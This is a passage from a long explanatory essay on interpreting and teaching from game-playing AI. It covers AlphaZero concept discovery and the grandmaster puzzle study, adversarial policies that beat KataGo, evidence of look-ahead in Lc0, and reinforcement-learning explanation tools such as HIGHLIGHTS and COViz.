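(As written, a list of zeros would satisfy every condition, much as the all-zero reward explained any behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning. The actual computation presumably requires a margin between the two lines, or excludes zero in some other way.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations. A position in the preferred line gives 5, 2 and 1, and the matching position in the inferior line gives 3, 1 and 4. The concept could be a high first number, a high second number or a low third number. In a second pair of positions, the preferred line gives 4, 1 and 6 and the inferior line gives 2, 5 and 3. Only a high first number fits both pairs.

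More comparisons narrow the choice in a real layer, too, so the researchers compared each preferred line with several inferior ones, some branching off at the first move and others later. They also reversed the inequality to allow for the possibility that AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, because the program's choice between them might have been arbitrary.

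A direction found this way comes from the network's activations, which no game record contains, but it may not faithfully explain the move. The conditions only ensure that a certain number is higher along the preferred line. To show that AlphaZero chose the line because of that number, a researcher would have to change the number inside the network and see whether the program then chose a different move.

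### Keeping concepts that are new and teachable

Many of the directions were useless for teaching because some applied to only one position and others matched familiar ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human concepts in the network.

To find less familiar ideas, the researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its network chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. AlphaZero had probably learned late in training whatever accounted for the different choices.

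The researchers then tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, from a point in training when it chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network's policy on some of the concept's example positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

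Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level on the concept that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Oddly, the concept-trained students also did better on random positions, so the examples may have been good training material in general.

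This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The remaining ones then had to pass a test of novelty, for which the researchers compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games. They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in which each set of activations varied:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

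They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This excluded a further 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

Passing the novelty test does not prove that an idea is new to humans, because an idea that players know but rarely get to use could also pass. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for long-term advantages, but argue that it can still be new in the kinds of position where AlphaZero applies it.

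To find examples of a surviving concept, the software ran AlphaZero's search on many positions. It kept those in which the preferred line scored at least as high on the concept as an inferior line at every step. The software had learned each concept from AlphaZero's games, but it grouped positions by the network's activations. Someone with only the game records could not have grouped the examples this way, because two positions can share a direction in the network while looking very different on the board.

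### A retreat instead of an attack

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king on f8, whose defences are weak. Most players would choose Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook, and hope to break through. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to White's back row in order to regroup the pieces on the queenside, the half of the board away from the black king.

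According to Schut and colleagues, the plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. It looks wrong because it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to improve the position.

A player who sees AlphaZero's main line can follow how White's pieces move. But that line begins with Qc1, so it doesn't show what goes wrong after the tempting move, Rxh5. To see that, the player would need a line that refutes Rxh5.

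The lesson of the line is also unclear. It might be that the pieces should switch to the other side of the board, that White should not hurry, or only that capturing on h5 is bad here. A second example of the concept, with different pieces and no capture on h5, would rule out the last lesson. If the pieces in that example also crossed the board, the first lesson would seem more likely. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, but say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

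### The grandmasters' scores

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all held or had held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores do not show who got which result.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The test had three phases:

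1. The player chose a move in four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations.
3. The player chose a move in four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never named a concept or said which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

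| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

For the fourth grandmaster, Schut and colleagues list a score of 7 out of 15 but give the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16, or 44 per cent. The improvement is one puzzle with either total.

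Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. They still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new ones.

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts in the study, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts were harder to teach, and that players may have overthought. The lesson itself could have caused the overthinking, since a player who has just studied a dozen surprising solutions might reject an obvious move that is right.

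### Players supply the reasons

The researchers also asked the grandmasters to summarise their thinking at each stage. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and said one was "hard to spot" even after they had seen the solution.

The most informative comment from a grandmaster is about a puzzle in which AlphaZero, playing White, moves its queen to d2. Later in the line, it gives up a pawn by advancing it to b4, which exposes White's king to a check. The grandmaster explained that the queen move prevents a black knight from going to e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square if White plays b4 later. The grandmaster found White's preparation for b4 the curious part of the plan and called it "not natural".

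In the published line, no black knight goes to e4. The grandmaster saw this threat without being shown it, just as John Fairbairn's professional audience could find a move that nobody had played out. The grandmaster's comment justifies the queen move well, and the line helped the grandmaster reach that justification. But the comment is not evidence that AlphaZero chose the move for any of these reasons.

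The comment also explains one puzzle, not the concept behind it. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a bishop move that provokes a pawn advance to h6, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues concede that what the two examples have in common may not be immediately clear. They suggest that the concept uses an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but this is their own description. They also mapped how the concept relates to human ones and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces.

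Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The grandmaster may have learned part of an idea that nobody could state, but with only four puzzles in each phase, the improvement may also be luck.

### Would they have improved anyway?

Unlike the student programs, the grandmasters had no control group. Nobody gave comparable players the same number of AlphaZero's solutions from random positions, so the study can't show that the choice of examples caused the improvement. The grandmasters may have learned a much more general lesson.

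Suppose a player's first choice in most of the early puzzles was a natural attacking move, but AlphaZero's answer was usually a quieter move. The player could decide to distrust the first move that comes to mind and look harder for an alternative. This would raise the player's score on the new puzzles without teaching them any of the three or four concepts.

Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming. They argue that top players are probably less susceptible to it than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. This is reasonable, but these players initially agreed with AlphaZero on only a quarter of the puzzles. They might well have looked longer for unusual moves once they knew what kind of answer to expect.

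The researchers could have checked for priming without recruiting anyone else. Each player studied different concepts, so each could also have tried new puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If scores rose as much on those puzzles as on puzzles for the player's own concepts, the player had probably learned something general rather than the specific concepts.

The two sets of puzzles were also different. Although the puzzles were allocated at random, the first set of 12 could easily have been harder than the second. This could explain the fourth grandmaster's gain of one puzzle. It is a less convincing explanation for the first grandmaster's rise from 0 to 5. If this player could already solve those five puzzles, and no others, a random split would have put all five in the second set only about 2 per cent of the time.

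Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles across the 13 concepts, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if someone repeated the study, and this one looks too small. The players gained 11 puzzles in total, with scores rising on eight concepts, staying level on three and falling on two. The results would vary least if five concepts had gained two puzzles each, three had gained one and two had lost one, and even then the standard error would be about 0.3. The average gain would then be almost three standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of some improvement but much weaker than the seven implied by the published figures.

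A simpler calculation ignores the size of the changes. If each of the ten concept scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Neither calculation accounts for all the results coming from the same four people.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of learning. It works well in the Qc1 position, because only one plan keeps the advantage. Where another move is nearly as good, a player could understand the position and still score zero, or score a point by choosing AlphaZero's move for a bad reason.

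The Lichess post raises a different doubt. Its author thinks that a grandmaster may know an idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they missed something in the calculation. AlphaZero calculates better, so a mistake early in the study doesn't prove that the player lacked a concept. This casts doubt on how new the ideas were, but it explains less of the improvement, because the players' general calculating ability can hardly have changed much during the study. AlphaZero's lines may have taught them which continuations were worth calculating, which would be useful even if they already knew every idea in those continuations.

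The study also leaves open whether the continuations helped, the same question that was unresolved for Leela Zero and the Go professionals. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves and continuations together, and no group saw only the moves. Players also could not enter a move of their own and see AlphaZero's reply. Schut and colleagues propose allowing this in future work, so that players can find out why the program did not choose their solution.

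For these reasons, the percentages are weak evidence of how well the method works. Schut and colleagues call the human part of the work "preliminary" and present the result as a proof of concept. The players were given no rule in words, yet they agreed with AlphaZero more often in positions they had not seen before, which takes more than copying moves. However, these four grandmasters could fill in far more of what a line leaves out than an ordinary club player could.

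### Later work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the teaching test by early October 2026. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the analysis covered only standard chess positions. It is not yet known whether the concepts would help in unfamiliar positions, such as those that arise when the pieces start on shuffled squares.

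Press and Golubev, by contrast, do not look inside the chess program. A language model proposes properties of a position, each written as a short computer program that returns true or false. The researchers keep the properties that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and use them to explain why one move is better than another. They test each explanation on positions the language model has not seen, including some that closely resemble the good positions but lack their advantage.

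Many explanations that language models gave without this method failed the test. One was "Black has a pawn on d6", which was true of the good positions the model had seen and false of the bad ones. But it was still true after White went on to play badly and lost the advantage. A grandmaster's account of an AlphaZero concept could be tested in a similar way. If the account is right, it should fit new examples of the concept and not fit similar positions that lack it.

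Fifteen titled chess players compared the new explanations with the language models' unaided ones and preferred the new ones in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the true preference could be close to even. The players only judged the explanations, so the result doesn't show whether reading them helps anyone choose better moves.

Other researchers cannot repeat the AlphaZero study exactly, because DeepMind has not released the program's code or games, and the grandmasters' individual solutions are private. But the puzzles are available, and a new study could look for concepts in Lc0 and recruit hundreds of club players. One group would study puzzles chosen by concept, and another would study random ones. Schut and colleagues warn that less expert players may need a different kind of teaching, so a poor result with club players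 would not mean that the grandmasters had learned nothing.

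## What strong play hides about the computation behind it

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had good reason to trust its solutions, since the program plays far better than they do. But a program this strong can still lack a basic skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported that KataGo misjudges the safety of one kind of group of stones so badly that a program weaker than most amateurs can beat it. Hardly any skill in Go is more basic than telling whether a group is safe, and KataGo's games had given every sign that it could do this better than any human.

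### A ring of stones

The researchers found the weakness by training another program, the adversary, rather than by studying KataGo's games. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own turns because its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it took the reply from KataGo's own network instead of looking for the best one. It could therefore predict KataGo's moves fairly reliably, as a good teacher can predict a student's, and it used those predictions to set traps.

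An adversary that starts from random play would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as the adversary started to win, and then raised the number of visits in KataGo's search.

The first weakness the researchers found was that the adversary could get KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. This had little to do with Go skill. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and repeated the training.

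This time the adversary learned to lure KataGo into surrounding some of the adversary's stones with a large connected ring, and then captured the whole ring. At 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

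For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A student who opened the position in KataGo a few moves earlier would have found a confident evaluation, and presumably a principal variation in which the ring survived, but neither would have justified KataGo's play, let alone explained it.

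Until then, KataGo's record had fitted two ideas equally well. Its network might have been able to tell safe groups from doomed ones in general, or it might have used a shortcut that works for the shapes in ordinary games. Large rings are presumably rare when both sides are trying to play well, so even thousands of excellent games could not show which idea was right. The two take-away rules were just as hard to tell apart until the opponent moved first.

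KataGo made this mistake repeatedly, even with enormous amounts of search, in positions that amateurs find easy. Professionals misjudge groups too, but this was a gap in understanding rather than a slip. The gap was narrow, since KataGo still judges ordinary groups extremely well.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network by comparing its activations on two positions, one containing a ring and one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few sets of them differed sharply in layer 26. Later training on ring positions altered the same sets. This suggests where in the network the problem lies, but not what the network computes there.

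### What a human learned from the adversary's games

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without help from a program. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several more of the strongest Go programs in the same way.

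Professionals had found it much harder to learn from AlphaGo's games in 2016. The adversary's games were probably easier to learn from because they all followed the same plan, which ended in an obvious capture. Pelrine also knew that the games contained a trick, and could try it on an opponent that would fall for it repeatedly.

Pelrine learned much more from the records than a list of moves, because the strategy also worked in new games, against other programs and at other handicaps. But the records did not show how the adversary's network arrived at its moves or why KataGo's network misjudged the ring, and Pelrine did not need to know either to use the strategy.

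### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent of the total. This worked against the original adversary. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

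Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two more ambitious repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's kind of neural network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in which any point can use information from any other directly. The table shows the results of attacks trained or adapted for each version. The second December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

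| Version under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks capture rings, but the rings differ in size, place and contents. People hardly notice the differences and find every version easy to defend against, but a program's defence against one version often failed against the next. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, describes an attack that starts by getting the program to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones with two empty points between them. These are normally strong connections, but in this attack they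 become parts of the ring. The attack won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits and only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the nine rounds of training had helped.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. An attacker using this trick beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

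KataGo's developer had suggested that the network learned to judge groups by a local method that fails when the group is large. The transformer's defeats suggest that the network's reliance on small neighbourhoods is not the cause, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about shapes that neither side tries to build. These appear to be the latest published tests, so it is unclear how well KataGo's current networks would do in them.

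### A future move inside a chess network

A program may also calculate more than an observer would guess from its moves. Without its search, the chess program Lc0 picks each move after a single pass through its network's 15 layers, yet it plays well enough to reach a rating above 2600 on Lichess. An observer might assume that it recognises patterns without considering any future move.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested that assumption. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have one clearly winning line, and kept about 22,500 that Lc0's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. (Moves here are half-moves, so the rook move is the third.)

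The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers could therefore interfere with a single square in the middle of the calculation:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and noted the probability it gave to the knight move.
2. They made a small change to the position, in this case on h6, and chose it so that it greatly affected Lc0's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's.
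3. They ran the network on the changed position and saved its activations.
4. They ran it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replaced the activations of one square with the saved ones.
5. They let the network finish and measured how much less it now favoured the knight move.

The measure was the log odds of the correct move. For a probability *p*, these are

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Swapping the layer 10 activations of the third move's square, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the 61 squares left after also excluding the changed square and the first move's square, swapping the most influential one lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take the same move to about 37 per cent.

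The two input positions differ only in what is on h6. If the activations for h4 differ at layer 10, the network must have computed something about h4 from the rest of the board. If swapping those activations between the positions makes the knight move much less likely, the network was using that result.

The swap alone doesn't show that the network had represented a rook on h4, because it might have recorded only that the square was important. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. Some of Lc0's heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there, and the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking it in heads for other pieces had little effect.

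Another head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, where the network needs it to choose its immediate move. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles.

The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations. This one scored each square *y* as the possible destination of the third move:

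$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_t + c$$

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> holds the activations for the first move's square and *h*<sub>y</sub> those for square *y*. The researchers fitted the tables of numbers *U* and *V* and the constant *c* to examples. The probe found the right square 92 per cent of the time. A probe trained the same way on a network with random parameters found it 15 per cent of the time, so most of the first probe's accuracy came from what Lc0 had learned.

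A student who sees only the knight move could not have discovered this, because a network that had merely learned that knight sacrifices near the king tend to work might play the same move. Changing h6 on the board would show the student that the choice depends on h6, but not whether the rook move was the reason. The swap provides evidence about the inner process, which the student could not determine even with complete knowledge of the network's policy.

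Jenner and colleagues selected sharp puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their results do not show how the network chooses a quiet move. They also followed only one line per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh half-moves. A probe could still find the seventh, but much less accurately.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so it seems to weigh both lines, but Cruz cannot say for certain whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of Lc0's network with simpler components whose role a person can interpret. They found readable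 tactical considerations and signs that the network pursues several of them in parallel.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A wrong move can be misleading too. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a policy from every layer of Lc0's network by passing that layer's activations directly to the part that chooses the move. In many puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the last layer did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648, using much the same filters that yielded 23,601 solved ones.

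About 87 per cent of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead seemed to work normally. A probe could find the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Cutting the connections that Jenner and colleagues had cut made the correct move even less likely. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's evaluation was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose.

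Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. This is good evidence that caution is part of the cause of the forgetting, although the researchers cannot yet say exactly how the network implements it. They tested only one version of the network.

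The network found the sacrifice but gave it too little weight and played the quiet move. An observer who saw only that move would naturally conclude that the network had overlooked the sacrifice, and a coach might respond by drilling it on finding sacrifices.

### What a principal variation reports

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Lc0's search on the forgotten puzzles, with the settings used in training. The search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The full program would therefore normally play the sacrifice and display the winning line, even though its network, without search, ranks a quiet move higher.

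In such a case, the displayed line explains the program's choice fairly faithfully. The program departed from the network's proposal because of what the search found after the sacrifice, and the line shows part of that. The line would be wrong as an account of what the network proposed.

The displayed line explains much less in the KataGo position where White should play Q5. The policy had almost settled the choice of Q5 before the search began, and the line was a by-product of that choice. The line also covers only about eleven of the nearly 500 positions whose evaluations the search averaged for Q5. It would be more faithful to say that the policy strongly favoured Q5 and the search did not change the choice, though this explanation would teach a student nothing about Go.

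The policy's preference for Q5 is hard to explain. Training pushed the policy towards the results of earlier searches, so the preference comes partly from lines that the program examined in similar positions during training and did not keep. The network may also represent its own future moves, as Lc0's does. In the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, these moves usually matched the principal variation. But the researchers had chosen puzzles that had one clearly best line and that the network solved, which makes a match much more likely. The same may not hold in a quiet position with several reasonable plans.

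A user could use a cruder version of the activation swap to test how much the program's choice depended on a displayed line. If the program still plays the same first move after the user forbids the line's third move, its choice did not depend on that continuation. The search may have found another good continuation, in which case the original line still justifies the move.

### Human concepts in the network's layers

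If a network's activations had nothing in common with human concepts, people would struggle to follow even an accurate account of its decisions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) gives this as the reason for looking for human concepts in the network. Probes trained for many chess concepts, at different layers and points in training, showed that AlphaZero acquired human concepts as it learned from self-play. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the example of the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, which probes detected most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

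*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports a different pattern in another network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers probed it for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes identified concepts with up to about 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers, which contribute most to strong moves, represent chess in a way alien to humans.

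A probe recognised knight outposts 84 per cent of the time in standard chess, but only 72 per cent in Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. The network may have tied the concept to familiar arrangements of pieces, or the probe may have done so because it was trained only on standard positions.

Probe accuracy may also drop in the deeper layers because a late layer has to produce a move, and so discards information it no longer needs or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A more complex probe did worse, but it may have had too few labelled positions to learn from. High accuracy in an early layer doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because that layer still contains much of the board as the network received it, and a probe can work out from the board alone whether a knight stands on an outpost.

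The forgotten puzzles suggest that human concepts can still matter late in a network. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 of 15, Lc0's network chose different moves, and usually better ones in those puzzles. They took the concept from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, and they expect that the network also has features that match nothing in that evaluation. Schut and colleagues likewise found directions in AlphaZero's network that human games do not account for. An explanation in familiar chess terms can therefore correctly describe part of what decided the move and still leave out other parts.

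## Programs that show alternative actions and changed situations

In the wordless ladder lesson, the teacher returned to one moment of the game, played a different move there and later removed a stone. Researchers have written software that does each of these automatically, mostly for video games and simulated driving, which almost anyone recruited online can follow. They use the word *agent* for the program that plays or drives.

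### Choosing the moments to show

Anyone who watches an agent for an hour will mostly see routine play. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm of that name that looks for the moments when the choice of action matters most. It gives each situation *s* an importance score:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* now and then continues as usual. The score is the estimate for the best action minus the estimate for the worst.

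In a board game, *Q* could be the chance of winning. Suppose that two positions each offer three moves.

| | Best move | Second-best move | Worst move | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Position B | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The score ranks A first because one of its moves loses the game. But if no student would consider that move, students learn very little from A, since the other two moves are almost equally good. B has only one good move, so it is closer to the positions that John Nunn marked with an exclamation mark. A later version of the score subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst, which puts B first.

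The original score would be particularly unhelpful in Go, where nearly every position allows some terrible move, such as filling in one's own eye. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may not make sense when there are many possible actions. Neither version accounts for which moves would tempt a particular student.

In the experiments, HIGHLIGHTS ran an agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five situations with the highest scores, each as a clip of 40 steps. Since the top five may all look alike, Amir and Amir also wrote a variant that compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it if the new score is higher. This lets the summary keep situations that are less important but different.

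The test of the method used three Pacman agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 rounds, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the points hidden, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

Participants chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play or from random moments, but the advantage over random clips was clear only when they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 rounds. Clips from the start misled participants comparing the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early on and some participants expected the ghosts to catch it. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips across all three pairs. The variant with more varied clips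 did better than HIGHLIGHTS for the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

An agent uses its own estimates to choose what goes into its summary, so a weak agent may miss moments that people would consider important. Strong programs can have the same problem. KataGo rated its games as almost certainly won until just before it lost its ring of stones. Most moves look equally safe under such an evaluation, so the summary would probably leave out the point at which KataGo could still have saved the ring.

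The clips are also unrepresentative by design. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such scores favour extreme situations, where the agent could do very badly. Someone who sees only these clips learns little about how the agent plays the rest of the time.

### Where two agents disagree

Two good agents can have similar summaries if they treat the same situations as important and act identically in them. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) therefore presents an algorithm that searches for situations in which the agents choose different actions. One agent plays while the software checks, at every step, what the other would do. When they differ, the second agent branches off for a few steps. The software records both paths, then returns the second agent to the point where it left. The agents later swap roles.

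The algorithm would find no difference between programs that follow the two take-away rules in games where the program moves first from 21 counters, but it would find the difference immediately if the opponent moved first. It doesn't require anyone to know the rules, but the simulation has to reach a position where they differ.

A long simulation can produce far more disagreements than anyone would watch, so the software ranks them by

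$$\left| V(s^{\text{first}}) - V(s^{\text{second}}) \right|$$

Here the two situations are those the agents reach a few steps later. *V* puts both agents' estimates of how good a situation is on the same scale and adds them. If two agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place, the score is zero.

Seventy-four people used the summaries to choose the better of two agents that guide a frog across a road and a river. One group saw disagreements between the agents, and the other saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary for each agent, made with the best-minus-second-best score. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. Several people in the other group seem to have marked down the strongest agent because a single clip showed its frog hopping between logs with no clear direction.

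However, Amitai and Amir's comparison changed both how the agents were displayed and which moments were chosen. The disagreement videos showed both agents on the screen together, which alone could make them easier to compare. Showing how both agents act in the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected would have separated the effect of the display from the effect of choosing disagreements.

In a second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a simulated motorway and judged which of two agents had more of a certain trait, such as a preference for speed. Disagreements helped significantly with only one pair of agents, largely because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of an agent trained to keep its distance from other cars happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Participants could easily mistake that agent for the one Amitai and Amir had rewarded for driving there.

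### The outcome of another action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapted this method to a single agent. Its program, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it continue normally for seven steps, and shows the result alongside what happened after its preferred action. On the simulated motorway, a red outline marks where the car would have gone.

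The participants had to work out what the researchers had rewarded each agent for. One agent, for example, earned up to 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. For each agent, people watched four situations and then judged which of two rewards mattered more to its driving. Some saw the COViz videos, some saw bar charts that split the agent's expected reward by source, and some saw both. A fourth group in the first study saw only a summary of the agent's driving. After exclusions, the first study had 115 participants and the second had 49.

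| What participants saw | Correct in study 1 | Correct in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward charts | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and charts | 64% | 63% |

Amitai and colleagues say the videos and the charts were each better than random guessing. But guessing between two rewards should be right half the time, so either the scoring was stricter than their description suggests or neither was much use alone. The advantage of combining them is much clearer, since it appeared in both studies. A video shows what the agent gave up by choosing as it did, and a chart shows how much that counted in the agent's estimates.

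A car that makes one odd move can often steer back. When the researchers tried selecting situations by differences in *Q*, the agents returned to their original path so quickly that the two videos looked almost the same. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that can hold the alternative action for a chosen time, or replace the agent's whole strategy with one the user asks for. Quick recovery is less of a problem in Go, because the opponent gets a turn before the player can correct a wasted move.

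The choice of alternative is a bigger obstacle to using COViz for teaching. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the agent's most likely alternative, but a strong Go program's second choice may be a move the student has never considered. The move that tempts the student could be the program's twentieth choice. COViz could show any action a user picks, but the researchers leave that to future work.

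### Generated situations

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) introduces changed situations with the example of a Pacman agent that does not take the shortest path to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have found the path. If it goes straight to the pill when the ghost is gone, the ghost was probably the reason. Go and chess teachers use the same idea when they change a position.

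A teacher can lift a stone off the board, but an Atari agent receives only an image, so the software has to draw a new one. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this in three steps:

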